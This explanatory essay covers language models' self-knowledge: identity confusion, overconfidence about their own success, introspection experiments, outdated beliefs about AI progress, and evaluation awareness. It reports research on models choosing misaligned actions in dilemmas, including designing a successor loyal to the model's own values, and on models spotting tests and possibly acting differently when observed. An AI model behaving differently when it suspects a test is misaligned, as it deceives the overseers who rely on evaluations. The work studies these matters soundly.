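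### Why GPT-5 might call itself GPT-4

Li and colleagues cite reports of GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through the API. GPT-5 would be in the same position one generation later. Its pretraining text would contain a lot about GPT-4 and almost nothing about GPT-5 beyond rumours. Its post-training data might include examples that OpenAI wrote for GPT-4, or that GPT-4 itself produced. Through the API, it would have no system prompt to correct it unless the operator wrote one. If its training established that it comes from OpenAI but not which version it is, its best guess would be GPT-4, the OpenAI model its training text covers most.

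This answer can't show that OpenAI copied another developer, since OpenAI made both models. It is more suspicious when a model names a different company, but this is still weak evidence of copying, because any developer that trains on the web will pick up some of the many ChatGPT conversations posted there. iFlytek gave a similar explanation for Spark. A model can also take the name from the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both called themselves Claude when the question assumed they were Claude, which is little reason to think that OpenAI and Google both copied Anthropic.

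When a model names a rival under persistent questioning, that is poor evidence that it was trained on the rival's responses, unless models without such training rarely give the same answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of models trained on a rival's responses name that rival, and so do 20% of models trained only on web text. The answer is then 1.5 times as likely if copying took place, so someone who thought copying 20% likely beforehand should raise that to about 27%.

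Li and colleagues tried to settle the matter by comparing the models' writing styles, using measures such as how often each part of speech appears. The confused models wrote differently from one another and from the models they named, so the researchers attribute the confusion to hallucination. These differences are good evidence that none of the confused models was just another model relabeled, but they are weaker evidence against partial copying, because a developer could mix some of a rival's responses into its training data and still get a model with a distinct style. Google DeepMind's experiment on date disbelief showed that a student model can pick up specific habits from such responses.

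#### What a name does to a model's advice

A wrong name can also distort a model's recommendations. Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o a system prompt that called it either ChatGPT or Gemini Flash, then asked it to rate the safety of a proposed medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-based chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-based one at 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12, respectively.

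GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash significantly favoured the side that matched their assigned name in 20 of the 24 comparisons of this kind, which also covered job candidates and security software. In a word-association task, they even preferred "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up, when the system prompt gave them that name. The differences in ratings are small, but the bookkeeper is asking for this kind of advice. If her model is wrong about who made it, it may favour the product of the company it mistakenly believes is its maker.

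### Predicting success before trying

A model's ability, unlike its name, varies from task to task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate.

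They measured overconfidence as

average predicted probability of success − actual share of tasks solved.

They also measured discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate the tasks a model can solve from those it can't. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

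An invented example with 20 tasks shows the difference between the two measures.

| Predicted chance of success | Tasks | Tasks solved | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 70% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Average 80% | 20 | 11 | 55% |

The model is overconfident by 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. There are 11 × 9 = 99 ways to pair a solved task with a failed one. The solved task has the higher prediction in 42 of these pairs and an equal prediction in 45. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (42 + 22.5)/99, or about 0.65. Subtracting 25 points from every prediction would remove the average overconfidence but leave AUROC unchanged, because the tasks would stay in the same order.

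The overconfidence can still cost money. If each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1, a task is worth attempting when the chance of success is above 50%. The model would attempt all 20 tasks and earn 11 − 9 = $2. With the lowered predictions of 65% and 45%, it would attempt only the first ten and earn 7 − 3 = $4.

In the real experiment, every model was overconfident, but most could distinguish to some degree between tasks they could and couldn't solve. The stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so greater ability did not reliably bring better self-knowledge.

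#### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model a series of nine programming contracts on the terms above, $1 for success and −$1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. The results of earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, so a model that began overconfident could learn from them.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost nothing. Sonnet 3.5's profits rose because it became somewhat less confident and much more cautious, not because it got better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%, even with a record of its failures in the same conversation. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their predictions, so the bad decisions came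 mainly from inaccurate predictions.

#### Confidence during a long task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models predict their own success better once they have started work. They gave ten models 499 real software repairs, each with a limit of 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test. After each call, they asked the model for the probability that it would eventually succeed.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so their ability to tell the two apart first improved and then fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at telling them apart, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others, and some did worse.

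A long record of a model's own work may look like progress whether or not the work is succeeding. For example, a model that has opened thirty files and edited five has produced a lot of text that resembles the middle of a successful repair.

The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so current ones may do better. But *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in other models, which overestimate their competence and attempt problems they can't solve. Training can improve a model's judgment of its own abilities, and reinforcement learning does this with less damage to its problem-solving than supervised fine-tuning does. One complication is that the training can change the ability the model is learning to judge.

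*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes models that almost never gave up on reasoning problems they couldn't solve. Qwen3-8B failed more than 65% of the problems at one difficulty level but hardly ever declined one. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only model to express doubt unprompted, and it did so in under 1% of cases. Larger models declined more often when the prompt encouraged them to admit ignorance, so they seem to have some relevant knowledge that they don't normally act on.

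### Can a model observe its own abilities?

Better-than-random predictions don't prove that a model has looked inward. A programming task can look hard to anyone who reads it, and a model may judge its chances just as an outsider would. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this. When the researchers slightly altered tasks that models had judged feasible, every model changed its judgement in more than 45% of cases. They infer that the models had been relying on memorised solutions, which would make familiar wording feel like ability. (A changed judgement is not always a wrong one, since a small alteration can make a task much harder.)

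Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to predict their own output. Each model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it had to say which of several words were on its list. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. This score may overstate its ability, because most of the words it was asked about were not on its list. A model that always answered "no" would have been right more than half the time.

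A stricter test must change something inside the model and check whether its self-report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, other than through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just produce a word. A model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" fails this test if it just learned the phrase in training.

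Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations as it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on ordinary text, and kept the difference as a representation of "all caps". He then added this to the model's activations in another conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an unexpected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have given the answer away. With the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and other models less often.

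Some self-reports draw on more than text, though unreliably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injected thoughts to post-training. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one, so its answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning didn't produce the ability. It appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

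These experiments concern introspection on concepts that researchers planted a moment earlier, which is very different from a model knowing how often it sorts contracts correctly. A model also can't learn its name through introspection, because its developer chooses the name, often late in development. Examining its own activations could not reveal whether it will be sold as GPT-5 or GPT-6.

### False denials of ability

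Early chatbots often began a refusal with "As an AI language model, I cannot", and for many requests this was true. The first version of ChatGPT couldn't browse the web, open a spreadsheet or look at a photograph. Its refusals, and people's complaints about them, are now part of the text that new models learn from. A new model that can do all these things might therefore tell a user that it can't open a spreadsheet.

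The evidence that models wrongly deny being able to do things is mostly anecdotal. Measurements of overconfidence are easier to find, partly because researchers usually test whether a model can do a task and rarely investigate why it declined.

Ezra and colleagues gave models about 1,000 questions, some harmless and some that a model should refuse, and had each model predict whether it would answer. In a separate session the model received the question itself, and in another it judged whether its reply was an answer. For nearly every model, well over half of the wrong predictions were that it would not answer a question it then answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32% of the time. This shows that models can have an outdated or exaggerated picture of their own restrictions, but the study tested what a model is willing to do, not what it can do.

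*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides the clearest measured case of a model denying an ability it has. The paper tested the suspicion that post-training had taught Gemma to deny having thoughts, and that these denials hid a real ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised its detection of injected thoughts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. So in many of the original trials, the model had denied something it could detect. Detecting injected thoughts is an unusual ability, and it has not yet been shown that the same training hides ordinary skills such as reading a file.

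*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) presents another benchmark, which compares 115 models by how often they deny having feelings or preferences. The paper raises the concern that a model trained to give a set answer about its inner life will also be less trustworthy when it describes its abilities. This concern is reasonable, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

Models also underrate what they know, as GPT-5 did with economic facts. When a model with a search tool makes this mistake, it looks up facts it could have given at once. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (2026) treats such needless searches and confident false answers as results of the same poor self-assessment, with the model underestimating its knowledge in the first case and overestimating it in the second.

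### How long a task will take

Models' estimates of their own working time are easier to check, because a clock can measure the actual time. Training text is little help in making these estimates, since it mostly describes how long people take to write a report or fix a program. The time a model needs depends on its size, the hardware and how many other users it is serving, and the prompt doesn't normally include this information.

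Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks and then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both often predicted about a minute for work that took a few seconds. Two small open models underestimated, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration, and their estimates had no significant relationship to the real durations.

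GPT-5 also seemed to judge duration by how difficult a task sounded. Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the harder-sounding task finished sooner, and GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only two. The models also misjudged how long a task had taken after they finished it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for replies that had taken 8, and "30 seconds" for multi-step jobs that had run for ten minutes.

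Newer models working as agents estimate their task times more accurately but still tend to guess too high. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, collected forecasts for 222 tasks, including programming, web research and document editing, and timed the same models on them in separate runs. The last column of the table gives the typical factor by which a forecast was too high or too low. For a ten-minute task, forecasts of 30 minutes and 3 minutes 20 seconds would both be wrong by a factor of 3.

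| Model | Median forecast | Median real time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× |

People usually underestimate how long their own work will take, so the models aren't just copying human optimism. Copying the length of human work could explain only part of their estimates, because in a preliminary test Fable 5 expected a skilled professional to need about four times as long as it would, and Sol expected about three times as long. These models have evidently learned that they are faster than people, but not how much faster.

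The models accurately estimated how long finished work had taken only when the record contained clues about time. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with those clues, and by a factor of 5.4 after Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and similar clues from the record. Sol had been getting the duration from the text, much as it would get today's date from a system prompt.

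### Too confident about the task, too modest about the system

A model can underrate and overrate itself in the same reply because its beliefs about its abilities come from different sources. Its idea of what systems like it can do comes largely from text about older systems with fewer tools. Its confidence about a particular job depends more on how familiar the job looks, and this can make it overconfident because the web contains many more finished solutions than abandoned attempts. A model might doubt that it can open a folder of contracts, expect the work to take days, and still be almost certain that it would file each contract correctly.

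The two mistakes can partly cancel out. Suppose the bookkeeper's model gives itself a 30% chance of being able to open the folder, and expects to sort 90% of the contracts correctly if it can. It then expects to sort

0.3 × 0.9 = 27%

of them correctly. In fact the file tool works every time and the model would sort 55% correctly, so its estimate is 28 points too low, and it tells her to look for another product.

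Her software supplier now adds a line to the system prompt that lists the model's tools. The model correctly raises its estimated chance of opening the folder to 100%, and its estimated chance of filing a contract correctly rises to 90%. The true figure is 55%, so correcting one of its two beliefs has made its overall estimate less accurate. It accepts the job and misfiles nearly half the contracts, though it expected to misfile one in ten.

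## What a model believes about AI in general

In June 2026 the bookkeeper's model recommended Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had shut down on 28 October 2025. The date comes from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), which lists retirements compiled from developers' notices. If her firm had written a program that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the program's first request would have failed.

AI systems have mostly improved over time, so old text about them tends to understate what they can do. A model's information about taxes can be just as old, but a tax threshold may have risen, fallen or stayed the same since the text was written. Writers also describe AI in ways that soon become outdated, such as calling a model the best so far or saying that no system can pass a certain test. A new model's training text covers only its predecessors, so if the model is better than all of them, that text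 already understates what AI can do on the day the model is released.

### How far behind the picture falls

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

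Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. A picture of AI that is 18 months old is therefore about

14 × 1.5 = 21 points

too low, slightly more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

The bookkeeper asks her question on 15 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 holds the record with 162.5 points. The table shows the best model that existed at each of four possible training cutoffs.

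| Training text ends | Best model at that time | Its score | Points below Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 36.3 |
| November 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 25.8 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 15.0 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 7.4 |

Each score is uncertain by a few points. The gap for the bookkeeper's model, in the second row, is larger than the yearly rate would suggest, partly because the record score rises in jumps. Less than three weeks after this model's training text ended, OpenAI's o1 beat o1-mini by six points. The last row is the cutoff of Fable 5, which scored at least seven points higher than every released system that its training text could have covered.

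A model that correctly infers that 18 months have passed since its training data ends, and extends the trend in that data, would still underestimate the current best score. Text written up to November 2024 mostly describes the period before reasoning models, when the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend for 18 months adds 9 points, but the true rise was about 21, so the estimate would be about 12 points too low.

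Old text can also be too optimistic about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts with results. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was 88%, but the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters guessed too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. A model that has read many such predictions could overrate AI on one test and underrate it on another.

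### A record that lasted six weeks

Scores on a single test can change much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score of any commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, at 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. A model whose training text ended in mid-2025 could reasonably call this benchmark unsolved, but it would be wrong to do so eighteen months later.

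In March 2026, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small game-like environments that the player has to figure out. Leading models at first scored under 1%. That spring, a blogger reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in a post titled *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, may well have learned from text like this that AI models cannot do the test, but it scored 30.2% when it was released on 24 July.

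ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) calls this the highest score "as of July 24, 2026". That statement stays true only with its date. A summary that left the date out was false by 2 September, less than six weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.

How much GPT-6 improved on the record depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. A model trained on those reports would overestimate this one improvement. The fair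 comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, because both models used the standard harness. OpenAI released the two models less than two months apart.

### What models know about other AI systems

These figures show how outdated a model's picture of AI could be, but not what models believe, because a model might allow for the time that has passed.

Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) made the closest direct measurement in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*. They gave a language model the name of an AI system, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from a benchmark, and asked what fraction of the questions the system would answer correctly. They then checked how often the model ranked the better of two systems higher. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon ordered 77–80% of the pairs correctly, compared with 64% for always choosing the newer system. Nearly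 all of this knowledge came from the name, since Claude did almost as well without the public facts.

All the systems in that comparison were older than the models' training cutoffs. Shan and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, whose training text ends in June 2024, on systems released after its cutoff. It beat the newest-first rule by 21 percentage points for systems released before that date, but did 4 points worse than the rule for later ones. When they weighted every pair equally instead of every benchmark, its advantage fell from 14 points for the earlier systems to 3 for the later ones. The advantage shrank under both weightings, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

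Old knowledge doesn't explain all of the drop. Shan and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical formula to features such as a system's developer, version number and release date. The formula was less accurate for systems released after Opus 5.5's cutoff than for earlier ones, and its accuracy fell about as much as Opus's did. Newer systems seem to be harder for any method to rank from their names.

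Opus's ranking of the newer systems was still 8 points better than a ranking by release date. But this advantage came from placing Anthropic and OpenAI systems relative to those of other developers. Among only the Anthropic and OpenAI systems, or only the others, Opus did no better than release date. It apparently had kept a useful belief about which companies make strong models, but had little information about the new models themselves.

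#### Why a good ranking can hide a lag

A model can rank AI systems correctly and still underestimate all of them. Suppose three systems answer 60%, 75% and 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and a model estimates 40%, 55% and 70%. The estimates have the right order and spacing, but each is 20 points too low.

Shan and colleagues' main measure would give these estimates full marks. They calculate the share of the differences between systems that a model knows as

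*K* = 1 − Var(*e*) / (*r* × Var(*a*)),

where *a* is the true accuracy of each system, *r* corrects for the limited number of questions, and *e* is the error left after subtracting the average error. In the example every error is −20, so nothing is left after the subtraction, Var(*e*) is zero and *K* is 1. This makes sense for their purpose, which was to predict differences between systems, but it removes exactly the quantity that would reveal an outdated picture.

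Shan and colleagues' prompt also included eight example systems with their measured accuracy, which gave the model some information about the current level. In a small pilot on 13 cases with systems from June 2026 or later, Opus's typical error was 30 percentage points, barely better than the 32 it would have had by guessing 50% every time. The pilot suggests Opus knew very little about these systems, but the reported figures don't show whether its guesses were too low. The researchers have released 1,514 of their forecasts, so others can check the direction of the errors, although most of these forecasts are about systems that Claude's training text already covered.

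#### Do models underestimate machine-learning experiments?

A second study seems at first to show that models expect too little from AI research. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing small machine-learning programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five leading models predicted how much each idea would change the score. When the actual change was 2 standard deviations (calculated from the changes on the same task), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted about 1.2 on average, and the worst, Kimi K3, about 0.5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of large changes.

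But any forecaster with imperfect information will show this pattern. If nobody can tell in advance which ideas will have a huge effect, the best prediction for those ideas is a moderate one. A better test of bias is to start from the prediction and ask how large the change turned out to be. The reported figures allow this, because the slope in one direction multiplied by the slope in the other equals *R*², the share of variation explained. For Opus 5.5 the reported slope is 0.61 and *R*² is 0.49, so

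actual change ≈ (0.49 / 0.61) × predicted change ≈ 0.8 × predicted change.

The same calculation gives about 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models. When a model predicted a change of a given size, the real change was smaller on average, so the experiment is no evidence that the models underrate AI.

### Old model names in code

A coding agent that believes the newest Claude is 3.5 Sonnet might write that name into a program, or replace a correct newer name that it doesn't recognise. Public code contains plenty of old names for it to learn from. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirement notices. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the model had been shut down, and in 94% of the programs that switched that late, a developer had typed the model's name directly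 into the code. The search found only projects that eventually made the change, so it missed abandoned programs that still contain the names of retired models.

An old model name does not always cause a visible error. In one project, a tool for identifying breeds called a retired model, and its error-handling code replaced the failure with a fixed answer, so the tool always returned "Golden Retriever".

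Kim also found that 43% of the changes carried a line crediting an AI coding assistant as co-author, but does not interpret this figure. The figure can't show whether assistants insert old names, because the assistant may have found the new name in the documentation, been given it by the developer, or originally written the old one.

The closest controlled evidence concerns software libraries, collections of ready-made functions whose names and uses change between versions. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study of eight Python libraries by Wang and colleagues, in which 25–38% of language models' function calls were to functions that the maintainers had marked as outdated. In another benchmark, GitChameleon 2.0, leading models succeeded on only 48–51% of tasks that required a particular library version. Giving models the current documentation helps, but they do not always follow it.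 Models may well make similar mistakes with the names of AI models, though an agent that can search the web can check a name in seconds.

Beyond this, there are only reports from users. In *Update LLMs to match OpenAI feature launches*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that ChatGPT lacks information about the company's newer models and that OpenAI's models invent ones that don't exist. Gemini's description of GPT-5.2 as a speculative model is a similar case. Such reports show that the mistake happens, but they can't show how often, because people rarely post when a model names the right system.

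### How to measure the lag

Apparently no one has measured whether models systematically underestimate current AI. The same goes for simpler questions, such as which model they call the newest, which benchmarks they call unsolved and how often coding agents replace a current model name with an old one.

A suitable test would ask models for facts about AI that change over time and have a known history, such as the best score on a given benchmark. The researchers would turn each answer into a lag:

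lag = today's date − the date on which the answer would have been right.

Suppose someone explains the Epoch scale to the bookkeeper's model, tells it the date is 15 June 2026, and asks for the best score any system has reached. The model answers 150. Epoch's trend line passed 150 in early August 2025, so the lag is about ten months. The model's training text ended more than 18 months before the conversation, so the model has made up almost half of the gap by allowing for progress. A lag of 18 months would mean that it had reported the state of AI at its cutoff. The lag could be even longer, because training text contains little about the last months before a cutoff. If the model overestimated AI, the lag would be negative.

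The researchers would need to ask the model each question with and without the current date. If the lag disappears when the model is given the date, its outdated beliefs about AI result from its belief about the year. If the lag remains, the model lacks news about AI or expects too little progress. They should also ask about another technology that has changed quickly, such as batteries. If the model is just as far behind on batteries, the problem is a general one with the passage of time and isn't specific to text about AI.

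Developers may also have trained a model to speak modestly about AI, which could look like an outdated belief. Researchers could help distinguish the two by asking about rival systems or by giving the model a task in which it has to act. For example, they could give a coding agent a program that already contains the correct name of a current model, ask for an unrelated change, and count how often the agent "corrects" the name to an older one.

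### What text about AI does to a model's behaviour

Old text may affect how a model acts, as well as the facts it gives about AI. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from a model's pretraining data, the model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, down from 45%. Adding text had a much larger effect.

Researchers used language models to generate about 11 billion tokens of documents, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. In one set, the AI takes the aligned action and the document explains why the AI avoided the misaligned one, while in another set it takes the misaligned action. Each set made up about 1% of the pretraining text of a different 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tested the models on similar dilemmas. In one test question, the model is designing its own successor and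 can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values.

Training on the documents about aligned AI lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%. The researchers had written the documents to match the scenarios in the questions. To check whether the model had just learned the answers, they held out 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, for which they generated no documents. The rate on those questions fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned something more general about how an AI behaves.

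The documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51%, and on the textbook questions the rate stayed at 40%.

Post-training weakened the effect without removing it. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning, trained them on pairs of better and worse responses, and then tested them with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model that had read about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. The difference between them had shrunk from 36 points to 25. Surprisingly, the model with extra documents about misaligned AI was *less* misaligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because it is easier to train away a behaviour that a model has already learned to represent.

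The researchers trained only one copy of each model. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use, and adding it might reduce the effect further.

The experiment offers suggestive evidence at best on beliefs about capability. Tice and colleagues varied what AI systems in the documents chose to do, but not what they were able to do, and they asked no questions about abilities. A model that has read thousands of accounts of assistants failing at long tasks might give up on such tasks early, but that is a guess by analogy. Testing it would take two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text describes the AI of 2022 or of 2026, and a set of tasks that both can do.

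#### A model that learns it is incapable

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* that a model's general belief about itself can limit what it does. They fine-tuned models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Some models learned reactions written as if by someone who believes they are incapable, and others learned reactions to the same events written as if by someone who believes they are capable. When later asked factual questions, the models trained on the incapable reactions were about three to six times as likely to answer "I don't know" to questions they had previously answered correctly.

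The training examples were about things like buses, but the effect appeared in answers to factual questions, so the models had learned more than a habit of wording. Early chatbots' refusals, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", are also first-person statements of inability. If they appear often enough in training text, they might make a new model less likely to attempt a task.

This comparison calls for caution. Wu and colleagues trained their models intensively on one belief, whereas a pretraining corpus contains all kinds of text about AI, much of it boastful. Most of that text is also written by people about AI systems, rather than as a model's own replies. On a questionnaire that measured how far the trained belief had spread, Llama 3.1 8B shifted by 22 percentage points after training on the reactions as its own replies, and by 16.5 points when the same sentences appeared as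 the thoughts of a person called Sam. Third-person text thus had a weaker but still substantial effect, at least in this concentrated form.

### One answer to a question that divides people

Models also take opinions about AI from their training text. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without a system prompt or web access.

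| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Kauk thinks the models' answer plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, further shaped by the developers' alignment training, and is unlikely to be an independent judgement. This would explain why models agree so closely on a question that divides experts. 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the question and its published answers may have been in the training data.

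The close agreement is good evidence that the models share a source, and somewhat weaker evidence of what that source is. The models did not simply repeat the result of the 2023 survey, since 10% is neither its median nor its mean. Averaging five runs per model removed some variation, whereas each researcher answered only once, but this can explain only a small part of the fivefold difference in spread. A person who asks several chatbots this question will probably get roughly the same number from each and may mistake the agreement for an expert consensus that doesn't exist.

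It is harder to tell whether the 10% rests on an outdated picture of AI. Newer models were trained on text about much stronger systems, yet Kauk found no association between a model's release date and its answer. The best estimate is that a model released a year later would answer about 10.5% instead of 10%, but the data are also compatible with a small fall. We would expect this if models inherited the figure from older text and it had little to do with what AI can currently do. But a well-informed model could also give a stable answer, for example if writers had already anticipated the progress in the older text.

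More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, about 13% at the top of the price range compared with 7% at the bottom. Kauk raises the possibility that these models draw partly on knowledge of their own abilities, but the survey can't test this. Unlike a benchmark score, the risk has no known true value, so nobody can calculate how many months out of date an answer of 10% is.

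Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers withhold published estimates from the training data. That would be expensive. A much cheaper test would be to ask the same models again after giving them a page of dated facts about AI in late 2026, and to give a comparison group a page of the same length about AI in 2024. If both groups still answered 10%, the figure would seem to have little to do with what the models believe AI can do. If the two groups' answers differed, then the risk a model states depends partly on how recent its picture of AI is.

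## How an outdated sense of the present affects beliefs about being tested

A page of facts about AI in late 2026 could unintentionally lead a model that believes it is 2024 to conclude that the facts are made up and that it is being tested. Gemini 3 Pro reached a similar conclusion about real news in February 2026.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to judge that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. It is one part of situational awareness. Developers test a model before release to learn how it will treat its users, but those tests are a good guide only if the model behaves the same way with users as it does in tests.

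### What gives a test away

Tests often look different from ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, list some clues from earlier research, including vocabulary specific to evaluations, tools for submitting a final answer, and unusually formal conversations. Sometimes one detail is enough to make a model suspect a test. In one case they mention, Claude 3 Opus was searching a text for information when it noticed a statement that didn't belong and remarked that this was probably a test.

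In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models notice such clues. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they took 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half came from tests and half from real use, and each half was split evenly between plain chat and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools. Nine models judged every transcript under five wordings of the question, and two people did the same for comparison. The score is AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separate tests from real use (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

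Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models, scoring 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, where human reviewers scored 0.996. Scores were lower on chat, with the best models between 0.71 and 0.77 and the reviewers at 0.81. Some models also named the benchmark that a transcript came from.

The models also classified too many transcripts as tests, and newer models were no better. AUROC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on the order of the estimates. The even split between tests and real use also hides how much the error would matter in practice. Suppose a model flags 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations. In an evenly split sample like Needham's, 90% of its flags are correct. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, the model flags about 110 real conversations for every test it catches, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

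Asking models about testing may also make them suspect a test, since some models in the study took the question as a sign that they were being tested. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same objection to every study that asks models directly, so they looked at a model's activations instead.

### From an old date to a suspected test

These lists of clues don't include the date. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists "temporal patterns" among the regularities that could reveal a test, but none of its eight experimental conditions varies them.

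The bookkeeper's conversation shows how the date could matter. Her model assumes that it is November 2024. It reads an invoice dated June 2026, then searches for AI products and finds pages about Claude Fable 5, a name absent from its training text. Because it treats its own date as almost certainly right, it concludes that someone has staged the material.

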